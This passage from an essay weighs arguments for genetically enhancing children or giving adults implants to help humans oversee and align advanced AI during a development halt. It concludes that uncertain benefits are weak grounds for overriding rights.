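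But almost anything passes a test like this, including compulsory enhancement. The result also depends on guesses that nobody can check. If some of the enhanced children grew up to work for AI companies and raised the risk by 0.04 points, the programme would do more harm than good. An effect this uncertain in both size and direction is weak grounds for overriding anyone's rights.

Genetic methods also depend on a halt lasting decades. If the halt fails early, the children will have been exposed to the risks for nothing. If it holds, there is time to test the methods on animals, debate them publicly and change the law by ordinary means, so the emergency is no longer a reason to skip those steps.

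Advocates can fairly reply that a halt is less likely to hold the longer it has to last. A halt with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has a 49% chance of lasting 35 years and a 40% chance of lasting 45. Waiting a decade to see whether the first enhanced children are healthy would therefore reduce the chance that the halt lasts long enough. This is a good reason to start laboratory research early, but a much weaker reason to experiment on children, because a fault in the method could injure a whole generation of them.

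For adults, the argument is stronger in principle. In 2021, British researchers deliberately infected healthy young volunteers with the coronavirus to speed up work on vaccines, and many ethicists accepted this because the volunteers understood the risk and the need was urgent. Informed volunteers could accept the risks of an experimental implant on the same grounds. But no current implant makes a healthy person reason better, so they would be taking those risks for very little benefit.

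The third premise is weakest for everyday oversight, where external aids are often enough. It is more plausible for aligning AI far more capable than people, though a long halt would help unenhanced researchers too. AI companies are creating the risk and, unlike the children, can already consent to bear some of the burden of reducing it.
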